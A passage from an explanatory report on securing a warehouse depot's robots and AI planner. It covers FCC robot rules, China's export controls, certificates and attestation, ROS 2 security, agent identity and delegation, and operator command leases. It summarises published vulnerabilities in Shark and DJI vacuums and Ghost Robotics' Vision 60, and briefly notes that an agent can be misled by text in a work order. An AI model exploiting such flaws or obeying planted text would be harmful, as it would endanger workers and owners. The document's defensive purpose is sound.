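Coverage depends on where a robot was made, regardless of the maker's nationality, so robots that an American brand builds abroad are covered too.

A fact sheet that the FCC (2026) issued the same day explains what the order leaves alone:

- People can keep using robots they already own.
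- Sellers can keep importing and selling models that the FCC had already authorized.
- Federal agencies can buy and use any of these robots, as far as this order is concerned.

For a model authorized earlier, the buyer should ask for the authorization and check that it is dated before 28 July. Nemko, a certification company, stresses that an authorization covers only the models named in it. For a robot without an authorization, Nemko recommends checking both the definition and the list of exclusions before assuming that the ban applies.

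Existing models may become harder to maintain. The FCC's ordinary rules would have blocked even security fixes for them, so the agency issued a waiver. According to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), they can receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. If the depot bought such a robot in January 2027 and kept it for five years, the waiver would cover only the first two. The FCC could extend the waiver, as it has for drones and routers, but the depot can't guarantee an extension by contract.

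Hardware changes are harder. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that new units of an older model must be identical to what the FCC authorized. In October, Intel received the first hardware waiver for robots, which lets it modify automated vehicles in its factories for one year. The depot should therefore ask how long the vendor can supply the original parts.

It should also ask who made the chips. Since 13 October, the FCC has refused to authorize some products containing processing components from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei. No complete list of the affected suppliers exists. The list of subsidiaries that Huawei filed did not include HiSilicon, whose chips led the FCC to block two products in October.

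### Conditional approval

A manufacturer can apply to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, to exempt a new foreign-made model. The application must describe the company's ownership, supply chain and manufacturing, and include a plan to move production to the US, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward* (2026). If the department finds that the robot or a whole class of robots poses no unacceptable risk, the FCC takes it off the Covered List and the maker can seek ordinary authorization.

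The first two approvals went in September to Husqvarna of Sweden, for robotic mowers, and ANSCER Robotics of India, for robots that carry goods in warehouses and factories. Neither approval has an expiry date, but both depend on the company following its production plan and on further vetting. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more companies approved by late October: T-Robotics of South Korea, for its automated guided vehicles, and four companies based in the US.

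A robot with conditional approval can be sold legally once the FCC has authorized it. Approval doesn't establish whether two units share a password, so the depot still has to run its own tests. The depot should also ask what happens to support if the vendor falls behind on its production plan.

Prices may also change. A presidential proclamation of 28 October raised the possibility of tariffs on imported robots, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026).

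### China's export controls

From 29 December 2026, Chinese companies will need a licence to export certain legged robots and related items. The Commerce Ministry says it is restricting them because they have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements.

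China's robot export controls set thresholds for weight, speed, range, operating temperature and the ability to jump or climb, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). They also cover some wheeled machines. NDTV Profit's *China To Restrict Robot Exports From December 29* gives the weight threshold as 80 kilograms with a battery or 65 without one, and notes that Unitree's R1 humanoid weighs less than 30 kilograms. The press accounts don't make clear how the thresholds combine, so a light robot might still need a licence because of its speed or its tolerance of extreme cold.

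For a buyer, the controls on parts and software may matter more than those on whole robots. They cover certain robot joints, along with operating systems for legged robots. A depot that already owns a Chinese quadruped could have to wait for a licence to get a replacement joint, or possibly a major software update. The purchase contract should make the vendor responsible for obtaining licences and require a stock of spare parts on site.

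### Country of origin or product testing

The argument for excluding robots by origin is mainly about risks that arise after the purchase. The depot can test a robot's software before buying, but the vendor can change that software later, and the government of the vendor's country may be able to order the change. The agencies behind the FCC order warn that foreign intelligence services could use the data robots collect and that someone could take control of the robots remotely. A test on two borrowed robots can't rule out either risk. Exclusion also helps small buyers, who may have nobody able to examine a robot's software.

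Buyers also face a supply risk that no security test would reveal. Chinese companies accounted for 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times. Beijing's new licences show that a government can interrupt the supply of robots and parts.

China objects that the US is being protectionist, as AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports. The complaint has some merit. Policy Gradients openly welcomes a "protected commercial market" for American manufacturers, and conditional approval requires a plan to move production to the US, which would not stop a robot from accepting commands from strangers. But a policy can both protect domestic industry and address a real risk. China's objection is also weaker now that China cites national security for its own controls.

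The reason to test each product is that poor security isn't confined to one country. The Danish companies Universal Robots and MiR and the American company Ghost Robotics, which makes the Vision 60, have all sold robots with serious flaws. A buyer who checked only the country of origin would have missed these flaws, and a criminal can exploit an open service on a robot wherever it was made.

Under the FCC order, a foreign manufacturer can keep selling an old model with weak security but needs an exemption to sell a redesigned model with separate keys and properly signed updates. The software waiver reduces this problem, but it doesn't help with faults that require new hardware to fix.

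Much of the disagreement depends on how much the buyer must rely on the vendor after delivery. If a robot works offline and the depot tests and installs updates itself, the vendor's country matters less, although testing could still miss a hidden function. If the robot needs the vendor's cloud to work, the depot relies on that company and its government every day. Testing is a better way than country of origin to decide whether a robot is secure enough to work near people. Origin is a good reason to limit the vendor's access, and it may be enough to justify refusing the robot at a site holding military secrets.

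### The depot's decision

Suppose the depot belongs to a US state, so the Pentagon's contracting ban doesn't apply but the FCC order limits what vendors can sell to the depot. The depot refuses any robot that fails the tests for unique credentials or signed updates, because it can't repair either fault itself. It also refuses a robot with a known flaw that lets an outsider take control of it, unless the vendor has named a version that fixes the flaw or the depot can completely block the route to it. The depot can admit a robot with other failures, subject to conditions.

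The depot has three robots to consider. The first two and their test results are invented, while the third is the real G1 EDU.

| Robot | Findings | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A new warehouse robot, made abroad, with conditional approval and FCC authorization | Passes all seven tests | Admit |
| Four more of the depot's current robots, a foreign-made model authorized before 28 July | Pass, except that they contact two addresses missing from the vendor's list | Admit with conditions |
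| A G1 EDU that a contractor wants to demonstrate | Two serious flaws with no confirmed fixed version; doubts about the protection of updates | Refuse |

For the four additional robots, the depot blocks both addresses and repeats the full-shift test to make sure nothing stops working. The vendor must supply original parts for five years and give a year's warning if it expects to lose permission to send updates. The depot names one person to check these conditions every six months, with the authority to take the robots out of service if any condition lapses.

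Keeping the G1 EDU off the depot's network would not be enough, because attackers can exploit one of its flaws over Bluetooth and the demonstration would put the robot within reach of a crowd. The depot would also refuse an American humanoid with the same record. It would reconsider the G1 EDU if Unitree named a fixed version and someone independent confirmed that the fix works. Even then, the depot would admit the robot only with the vendor's connection blocked, and would keep it out of rooms where its cameras could record anything sensitive.

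## Giving robots and AI agents an identity that can be checked

Once the depot has admitted a robot, the fleet server must recognise it every time it connects. A name or serial number isn't enough, because another computer could send the same one. The fleet server has to prove its identity too, or the robots would take jobs from any computer on the network. Methods for identifying robots are well established, but those for AI agents, which also need identities, are less settled.

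### How a robot proves which robot it is

A robot's proof of identity starts with a pair of matching keys. The robot signs messages with a private key, and anyone who has the public key can check a signature but can't produce one. Ideally, a security chip in the robot, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), creates the private key and signs the messages, so the key never leaves the chip and a thief who copies the robot's disk doesn't get it. But an intruder who controls the robot's computer can still have the chip sign messages for as long as the break-in lasts. Chip designs can also have flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic's Claude models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design, and the flaw now has a patch.

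A signature shows only that the sender can use a particular key. To link that key to robot 7, the depot runs a certificate authority, a server that signs short statements called certificates. Each certificate contains a robot's name, its public key and an expiry date. Before the authority signs, a technician should stand next to robot 7 and confirm that the request came from it, since a mistake could give another machine a certificate in robot 7's name. Certificates aren't secret, and nobody can use a copy to impersonate the robot without its private key. A certificate also gives no information about the robot's condition, so robot 7 keeps the same one after someone fits a heavier gripper or knocks a scanner out of line.

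When robot 7 connects, it and the fleet server carry out a handshake. In simplified form, each sends its certificate and a new random number, signs the number it receives, and checks the other's signature using the public key in the other's certificate. Because the numbers are new every time, an intruder can't get in by replaying an earlier handshake. The two machines also agree on temporary keys to protect the messages that follow.

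Mutual authentication, in which each machine proves its identity to the other, is the usual defence against someone who gets between them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker in that position could cut off the real operator of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 quadruped and stop them taking back control. But the authentication handshake doesn't show that later messages are sensible, and an intruder who has taken over the fleet server can easily complete it.

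Attestation checks which software the robot is running. As the robot starts up, it calculates a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, and the security chip records the fingerprints. When the fleet server requests the record, the chip signs it, and the server compares it with a list of approved versions. A related feature, secure boot, stops unapproved software from starting.

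The G1 EDU, which the depot refused to admit, shows the limits of attestation for a buyer. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the researcher who found the robot's flaws says that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked the fix himself. Attestation could show that a G1 EDU runs that version, but not that the fix works. It also normally covers only what the robot loaded at start-up, so it can miss an intruder who breaks into a running program later. If the list includes an AI model's file, the server can detect a swapped model, but nobody can predict from the fingerprint what the model will do.

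All four steps depend on the mathematics behind the signatures. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that leading AI companies had found weaknesses that seriously endanger encryption. If one of those weaknesses affected a robot's signature method, an attacker might be able to forge every proof described above. So the depot should ask vendors whether an update can replace the method or whether it is permanently built into the robot's chip.

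### Identity and permissions in ROS 2

Many robots run on ROS 2, a free software framework in which small programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. One program might publish laser scans on a topic while another reads them and publishes wheel speeds. Most ROS 2 systems send these messages using a standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS).

Security in ROS 2 is off by default. Without it, any program that can reach the robot's message network can generally read and publish on its topics, including the one for wheel speeds.

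When an integrator switches security on, each program gets a private key, a certificate and a signed permissions file listing the topics it may publish and read. At the depot, the scanner program could publish only scans, so an intruder who took it over could send false scans but couldn't drive the wheels directly. The safety controller wouldn't use the false scans because it has its own connection to the safety scanners.

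Two shortcuts weaken this arrangement. Several programs can share one set of security files, and an intruder in any of them then has the permissions of all. ROS 2 also has a permissive mode, in which a program with no security files starts without protection, whereas in the stricter mode it doesn't start. A robot in permissive mode can work normally for months with one program unprotected, so the depot should test for this by removing a program's files and checking that it doesn't run.

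The ordinary ROS 2 handshake doesn't include attestation. The 2026 survey *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* cites a 2024 proposal to add attestation to DDS using a TPM.

Integrators often leave security off because they expect it to slow the robot down. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured the delay on wired and wireless links with encryption and tamper checks switched on. Delay rose mainly for small messages, noticeably at 32 bytes, because security adds a fixed overhead to each message regardless of size. The increase mattered less for larger messages, since sending the data took most of the time. Security also reduced the number of small messages the system could send per second, unless it bundled them. The tests used hospital monitors, so the exact delays won't apply to a robot, but the pattern probably will because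 the messaging standard is the same.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compared ROS 2 delays over a million samples in four set-ups: no protection, DDS security, a virtual private network (an encrypted tunnel between computers), and both together. An operator might well want both, because the tunnel protects traffic between machines but doesn't limit what a program inside it can publish.

The load on the processor also depends heavily on the number of messages. If one of the depot's robots sends 2,000 small messages a second and protecting each takes 20 microseconds (a figure invented for illustration), the work takes up 4% of one processor core. Bundling ten messages at a time would remove most of that load. But at 500 messages a second, the oldest message in each bundle would wait 18 milliseconds, and delay adds to the separation distance, so bundling suits battery reports better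 than wheel-speed readings.

### Keeping the certificates current

Certificates expire so that a stolen key can't be used indefinitely. The depot's certificates last 90 days, so its 20 robots need 20 × 365 ÷ 90, or about 81 renewals a year. If 1% of renewals fail, the depot has one failure about every 15 months. A robot with an expired certificate can't complete the handshake, so it gets no new jobs. If staff take a day to notice and fix the problem, the depot loses 200 tasks.

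Shorter certificates limit theft more tightly but fail more often:

| Certificate lifetime | Renewals a year | Failures a year at 1% | Tasks lost a year | Longest use of a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 0.2 | 40 | 1 year |
| 90 days | 81 | 0.8 | 162 | 90 days |
| 7 days | 1,043 | 10 | 2,086 | 7 days |
| 1 day | 7,300 | 73 | 14,600 | 1 day |

The last column is correct only if every renewal comes with a new key and a thief can't request a renewal. The depot can also cancel a certificate early, but this works only if the other machines check the list of cancelled certificates.

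With 90-day certificates, the average loss is about 0.01% of the 1.46 million tasks the depot completes in a year, which is easy to accept. But if the depot sets up all 20 robots on the same morning, their certificates will also expire on the same morning, and a fault in the certificate authority that day would stop the whole fleet. Spreading the renewals out to one every four or five days avoids this.

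The fleet server's certificate deserves as much attention as all the robots' certificates combined. It needs only about four renewals a year, so at the same failure rate it would lapse about once every 25 years. But a lapse would stop all 20 robots and prevent 4,000 tasks a day, which also averages out to 162 tasks a year.

The depot can avoid most of this loss by having the robots renew their certificates on day 60. This means 122 renewals a year and slightly more failures, but staff have 30 days to fix each failure before any robot stops. Someone still has to receive the warning when a renewal fails, and a robot whose clock is wrong may still reject a valid certificate.

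### The Shark vacuums

Someone with a valid certificate can still do harm if its permissions are too broad. Each of Shark's connected vacuums had its own certificate for Amazon's cloud service, which passed commands to the machines. A researcher known as tokay0 took one apart and found that its certificate allowed its holder to send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same cloud region, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026). He tested this on two vacuums he had bought and could control one with the certificate from the other. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also view the live camera feed and get the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

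The cloud service for Shark robot vacuums could identify which vacuum a certificate belonged to, but the manufacturer, SharkNinja, had never restricted the certificate to that vacuum. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State called this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026).

The researcher says he reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. SharkNinja fixed it nearly five months later, on 20 July, and told Vacuum Wars (2026) that it had "completely addressed" the problem. The fix was in the company's cloud service, so owners didn't have to install anything, but they also couldn't have fixed the flaw themselves in the meantime.

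DJI's robot vacuums had a similar fault. A man who wanted to steer his own vacuum with a game controller found that DJI's servers accepted its login token for roughly 7,000 other vacuums in more than 20 countries, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week*. DJI fixed the flaw after learning of it.

Permissions this broad would cancel the benefit of giving each of the depot's robots its own key. If any robot's certificate allowed commands to the other 19, a single leak would expose all 20, as it would if they shared one key.

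The depot's purchasing test would not have caught the Shark fault. It checks that one robot's credentials fail on the other, but the Shark certificate was used to log in under its own name and then send commands to a different machine. So the depot adds a test in which robot 7 connects normally and tries to send robot 8 a job, which the fleet server should refuse.

### Zero trust on a factory floor

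Zero trust is a security design in which the system checks each request separately, and a machine does not get access just by being on the internal network. It is a model of technical trust, in which the fleet server accepts a message because the sender's identity, permissions and current condition pass its checks.

RoboticsTomorrow's *How Does Zero Trust Apply to Robotics?* gives the example of a maintenance laptop that can update a robot's firmware but can't reach unrelated controllers. The article also recommends that if a robot starts contacting unfamiliar addresses, it should be blocked until a policy server approves the traffic. Both measures would have helped against the intruder who used an internal computer to remove the depot's slow zone. Zero trust works well alongside network zones, which limit how far an intruder can get if one of the checks has a flaw.

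However, parts of the design are poorly suited to factory equipment. A conveyor controller from 2005 may have nowhere to store a key. The depot can put a newer device in front of it to check incoming commands, but the cable between the two remains unprotected.

Checking every message would also be impractical. If each robot's motion control sent 500 commands a second, the policy server would have to handle 10,000 queries a second from the 20 robots. A more realistic approach is to check identity and permissions when a connection opens and again whenever either changes, and to protect the messages in between with the temporary keys from the handshake.

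The hardest problem is deciding what a robot should do when a check fails or the policy server goes down. If an office system refuses access, somebody waits for a document. A robot that refuses all commands may be holding a box over a bench or blocking the fire exit. The depot's robots should therefore accept no new jobs, but finish their current movement and park in a designated space, within the safety controller's limits. The emergency stop must always work without a permission check.

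RoboticsTomorrow also suggests automatically restricting a cobot that runs software with known flaws. Restricting remote access is reasonable, but if the restriction also covered ordinary work, a site that must retest a certified machine before updating it could lose the machine for weeks. It would also stop all 20 robots on the day a flaw in their shared software was disclosed.

Sites can adopt the model in stages. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, has built 19 zero trust demonstrations with 24 vendors. NCCoE (2026) presents them as ways to move gradually from existing equipment. The depot would start with the fleet server because one bad change there affects every robot.

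### Why an AI agent needs its own identity

Giving the depot's AI planner a clerk's login is the quickest way to connect it to the fleet server, but the records would then show that the clerk had sent a robot to rack C14, whether she had asked for it or the planner had misread an order. The planner could also do everything the clerk can, including jobs unrelated to moving stock. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes the same gap in office systems, where logs record which employee's account was used but not who or what was using it.

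In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* recommended that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. CISA and partner agencies give similar advice, according to Enterprise Security Tech. This advice is hard to put into practice across a large organisation. The US government, for example, still has no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents across its agencies, as Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

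SPIFFE is an open framework for giving identities to running programs, which engineers call workloads. SPIRE, software that implements it, puts a small helper program on each computer. The helper first proves to a central server which computer it is on, for instance with the computer's TPM. When the planner starts, it requests an identity from the helper. The helper checks with the operating system which program made the request, compares the result with entries that an administrator has registered, and passes the planner a short-lived certificate. The planner then uses the certificate in the same kind of handshake as the robots.

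This means nobody has to store a password in the planner's settings, where people often leave credentials unprotected. The certificate shows that the right program is running on the right computer, but not whether the program has just read a misleading note in a work order.

### How a person delegates authority

The planner's identity doesn't establish whose work it is doing. That takes delegated authority, which is permission that a person passes to an AI agent for a stated task, scope and time. Many systems handle it with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program get limited access without a person's password. For the clerk's order of twelve boxes of water filters, it could work like this:

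1. The clerk logs in and submits the order.
2. The planner sends an authorization server its own certificate and evidence of the clerk's request.
3. The server checks both and issues a token, a small signed file that names the clerk, the planner, the permitted action, the system that should accept it and an expiry time.
4. The planner sends the token to the fleet server along with its plan.
5. The fleet server checks the signature, the names and the time, and refuses any plan that goes beyond the permitted action.

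Permission to "move stock" would cover every rack in the building. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows a narrower permission, such as "from C14 to packing bench 3". With that token, the fleet server would refuse a plan that took the boxes to the north door, whereas with the broader one it would need a separate rule to catch the mistake. Even a narrow token can't stop the planner from carrying out the right task badly.

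Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. NIST points to Demonstrating Proof of Possession, a method that ties a token to a key, so a thief would need both. Short lifetimes also help, since a thief could use a 15-minute token for only about one 35,000th as long as a year-long access key.

Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to each other. If the planner asks a stock-checking agent to find the filters, that agent needs permission only to read the inventory. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry the original request along the chain and narrow the permissions at each step. In *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, the OpenID Foundation asked NIST to steer organisations towards practical standards like this one, and warned that teams will take shortcuts if the requirements are too burdensome.

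### What NIST has and hasn't settled

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The concept paper, published in February, consists largely of questions. Some are basic, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether the identity should last or exist only for one task. Others concern how to issue and cancel an agent's keys, tie its actions to a person's approval, and limit the damage after someone has manipulated the agent through text it reads.

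The depot's hardest problem is giving an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. This is easier for a warehouse-planning agent than for a general office assistant, because the list of racks, benches and permitted movements is short.

The paper's three possible use cases are all office software: agents that help staff with calendars and documents, agents that analyse security data, and agents that develop and release software. The project also leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources for now. If the depot's robot vendor used its own AI agent for remote support, the project might barely cover that agent.

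NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. It published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

On 27 October, the agency followed up with ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Under these principles, each agent is an accountable identity that an organisation can trace to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from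 its decisions about what to try, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

Two industry coalitions had asked for something close to that last point. They wanted records to distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. At the depot, that means storing the clerk's order with the planner's plan.

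NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't meet every tenet. It plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with working examples. For now, buyers can use the tenets to question vendors, but they can't ask for a product that NIST has shown to meet them all.

The office use cases also don't cover tokens that expire while a robot is in the middle of a physical task, a problem every robot site will have. If an agent's token expires while it is editing a document, the software can refuse the next change and keep the last saved version. But if the planner's token expires while an arm is holding twelve kilograms of filters above a bench, refusing the next command could leave the load hanging there. The depot's fleet server therefore checks that a token will outlast the task before the robot starts. If a task overruns, the robot may set down what it is holding, but it can't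 pick up anything else until the planner has a new token.

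## Checking who is operating the robot

The depot's fleet server recognises robots and the AI planner by their certificates, but operators have to prove who they are in some other way, often while wearing gloves, beside a noisy conveyor, during a shift change. The depot also has to decide what each person may do, keep two people from commanding the same robot at once, and notice if someone else picks up the controls.

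### Passwords, keys, badges and biometrics

| Method | What it proves | How it fails at work | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password on the control panel | Someone knows the password | Hard to type in gloves; the next shift carries on under the same login | First set-up, before anyone has a named account |
| Key switch | Someone at the machine has a key | Works in gloves and noise, but people leave the key in the lock between shifts | Choosing manual or automatic mode at the machine |
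| Personal badge | Someone has a particular person's badge | Works in gloves and noise, but people lend badges or leave them in the reader | Routine operation |
| Multi-factor login, such as a badge and a PIN | Someone has the badge and knows the PIN | Slow in gloves; codes sent to a phone don't work where the site bans phones | Remote control, programming and safety settings |
| Biometrics | Someone's body or behaviour resembles a stored record | Gloves block fingerprint readers, masks hide faces and noise drowns out voices | A second check at a clean, quiet console |

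If six operators share a password, the depot can't tell which of them drove a robot into a rack. When one operator leaves, the depot has to change the password for everyone, whereas it can cancel a single badge in seconds. A key switch doesn't identify the operator either, but an intruder on the network can't turn it, so it is a good extra condition for work that operators should do only at the machine.

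Multi-factor login works best when the factors are of different kinds. A password and a PIN are both things a person knows, and a colleague looking over the operator's shoulder could learn both.

Biometric systems compare a new reading with a stored record and accept it if the two are similar enough. Stricter matching generally reduces false acceptances, where the system accepts the wrong person, but causes more false rejections, where it rejects the right one. A thief can also copy an operator's fingerprint, which the operator can't change.

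If an operator had to repeat a 20-second multi-factor login for each of the 222 tasks in a shift, the logins would take 74 minutes. Even two-second badge taps would take more than seven minutes. So most sites let people log in once. But confidence in the operator's identity then fades as time passes, according to Almohamade's (2022) University of Sheffield thesis, *Continuous Authentication of Users to Robotic Technologies Using Behavioural Biometrics*. Almohamade adds that repeated logins can be very disruptive for someone who has to take off protective gloves, and that workers may bypass passwords and identity cards.

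### Permissions that depend on training

Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot that companies use for inspection, has two kinds of account. An administrator can configure the robot, while an ordinary user can only operate it, according to the manufacturer's white paper *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024). Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) describes a similar division for its warehouse robot. Each unit also comes with its own random passwords.

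Two roles are too few for the depot. An integrator who needs to edit a route shouldn't automatically be able to change a force limit, and a good operator on the floor may have no practice at driving through a camera. The depot therefore separates four permissions:

| Permission | Who can have it | Training | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tasks and clear jams | Operators | A course on this robot model, renewed yearly | Badge |
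| Reprogram tasks and edit maps | Integrators | Programming, plus testing changes before use | Badge and PIN |
| Change safety settings | Integrators and maintainers | Risk assessment and stopping tests | Badge, PIN and key switch at the robot, with a second person's approval |
| Take remote control | Named operators and vendor staff | Driving with a limited view and delayed video | Badge or security key, PIN, and approval from a supervisor on site |

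The login system reads the training records, so a permission ends when the training expires. With 18 operators on yearly renewals, one renewal falls due about every three weeks. The depot sends a reminder a month ahead, because a badge that failed at the start of a night shift would leave it without an operator who normally handles 222 tasks.

Contractors need access for days at most. Orbit, the fleet software for Spot, lets an administrator create a temporary account that expires at a set time. The account holder can log in with a password or a unique link. Anyone with the link could log in, so the depot should protect it like a password.

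Programs need limited accounts too. Clearpath Robotics' *Spot Platform Configuration*, an older guide for connecting Spot to ROS, recommends giving the connecting software its own account without administrator rights.

### Why only one party should hold command

Two people with valid logins can still create a hazard if they control the same robot at once. Suppose an operator at the depot is backing a robot away from a bench where a packer is kneeling, while a vendor engineer who can't see the packer drives it forward to test a wheel. The robot lurches back and forth, and the operator and engineer each think it isn't responding properly, so they send more commands.

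A control session prevents this by giving one identified operator or program control of the robot for a period. At the depot, the fleet server usually controls the robot, and an operator takes over to clear a jam. Other people may watch the video or read the battery level, but the robot rejects their commands, except an emergency stop.

### How Spot controls access and command

Before Spot moves, a program has to log in, match its clock to the robot's, take command, turn on the motors and then send a movement command. If the owner uses the software stop, the program has to set it up before turning on the motors. The clocks have to match because commands can have an expiry time. If a program's clock is an hour slow, the robot would treat a command meant to last ten seconds as already expired.

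At login, the program sends a username and password and receives a token, which it includes with later requests. According to Boston Dynamics' *Base Services*, the token works for 12 hours and only on the robot that issued it. After six failed attempts in a row, the robot refuses logins for a minute. This limits someone guessing passwords to roughly 8,640 tries a day, too few to have a realistic chance of finding a random 12-character password. The lockout also delays legitimate operators who repeatedly mistype their password, for example because they are wearing gloves.

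The token lasts 12 hours, four hours longer than an eight-hour shift, and a program can renew it without asking for the password again. If the outgoing operator leaves a tablet logged in, the next one can drive the robot under the outgoing operator's name.

To take command, the program must separately acquire a lease, which Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes as ownership of the robot for the purpose of controlling it. Only one program at a time can own the lease for a given part of the robot. That program sends regular signals to show that it is still in contact. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another program can acquire it.

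The robot numbers its leases so that it can recognise old commands. If a tablet has lease 5 and a supervisor's program takes over with lease 6, the robot rejects any command that then arrives from the tablet, including one delayed by a poor wireless connection. A lease's owner can also delegate it to another program, such as one for navigation, and take it back later.

Spot allows separate leases for the arm, the gripper and the legs. The depot should give one person control of the whole robot, because otherwise someone could drive it away while another person is using the arm inside a rack. The lease lists the names of programs that have held it, so the depot needs the login records to work out who was using them.

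A program can take a lease by force, but Boston Dynamics advises that only a person who knows what they are taking control from should do this. In its system, a program can "acquire" a lease only if no one is actively using it, and needs a different command to force a takeover. In software from DroneDeploy, the function called "acquire" takes the lease by force if another program has it. An engineer used to Boston Dynamics' system could accidentally interrupt someone's work when using DroneDeploy's.

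The software stop guards against lost contact by cutting power to the robot's motors if no valid check-in arrives within a time limit. The owner registers one or more programs that must check in with the robot as described in Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*. At each check-in, the robot supplies a new number, and the program must send the correct reply at the next one. The program can also trigger a stop itself. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends letting the robot sit down first where possible, because it drops if the power goes off abruptly.

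This protection depends heavily on the settings. The time limit can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or just over 18 hours, and since software version 3.3 an owner can run Spot with no software stop. Short-lived commands give faster protection. If one of the depot's robots drives at 1.5 metres a second and each command lasts half a second, it travels at most 75 centimetres after the last command before it starts to brake.

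Spot's newer system for lost contact can respond in stages. An example in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* records the problem after 10 seconds, starts sending the robot back after 15, turns off the motors after 25 and shuts the robot down after 60. If a program ties these instructions to its own lease, the robot deletes them when it issues the next lease. The new owner gets a default rule for marking the lease stale, but has to add any rule for returning or stopping. A handover could therefore leave the robot less protected than before, even if no one makes an obvious mistake.

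### A handover at the depot

Suppose a shift ends while an operator is clearing a jam and a robot has a box halfway out of a rack. The depot uses this procedure:

1. The outgoing operator stops the robot, makes sure the box is stable, and tells the incoming operator what the robot was doing.
2. The incoming operator logs in under their own name and checks the cameras, the load and the people nearby.
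3. The outgoing operator gives up command and logs out. The robot stays still while nobody has command.
4. The incoming operator takes command, sets the response to lost contact, and makes one small movement to confirm control.

If every robot needed a 30-second handover at each of the three shift changes, the depot would lose 30 minutes of robot time a day, or about four tasks out of 4,000.

If the outgoing operator can't hand over command, perhaps because they have fainted or their tablet has broken, a supervisor may take it from them. The console first shows the supervisor who has command, what the robot is carrying and whether it is moving. It also records the supervisor's name and reason for taking over.

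### The flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, which armed forces use, lacked several of these controls. INCIBE's October 2025 advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, described three flaws in version 0.27.2. Most seriously, the robot accepted control messages without encryption or authentication, so an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control. The robot's physical ports also accepted connections without a login, and its app contained stored credentials that could give an attacker access.

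In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more, this time in version 5.5.0 of the app:

- **Missing login:** Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, drive it, and stop or restart it.
- **Unnoticed second sessions:** An attacker with a modified app could connect while the real operator was working, watch the live video and partly interact with the system. The operator stayed connected and had no sign of the intruder.
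- **Operator shut-out:** The robot and its controller had no cryptographic way to detect altered or forged messages, so an attacker on the local network could shut out the operator and send their own commands.

Spot's design addresses each of these differently. Its login should keep strangers out, and its lease should stop a second person from driving. Someone with a stolen login could still watch through Spot's cameras, which don't require a lease. An attacker could also block the radio signal, but without a login they couldn't take over the stale lease, and the software stop could turn off the motors. A buyer should still test Spot, because this comparison relies on the manufacturer's description of it, whereas outside researchers found the Vision 60 flaws.

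INCIBE reported no fix for any of the six flaws, and its page on the first three still listed none in July 2026, nine months after publication. The change from version 0.27.2 to 5.5.0 isn't evidence that Ghost Robotics repaired the older flaws, especially since the later version also lacked a login. A buyer should treat all six as unfixed, as the depot did with the G1 EDU's flaws. INCIBE did not mark any of the six as exploited.

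### Checking that the operator hasn't changed

Spot's token shows that someone logged in, and its check-ins show that a program is still responding, but neither can show that the person who logged in is still holding the tablet. An operator might put the tablet down to help a colleague, and a visitor might pick it up.

Continuous authentication keeps checking the operator's identity during the session. A simple version locks the console when the operator's badge moves out of range, but this fails if the operator walks away without the badge. Another version uses behavioural biometrics, which identify people by behaviour such as how they type, walk or push a robot arm.

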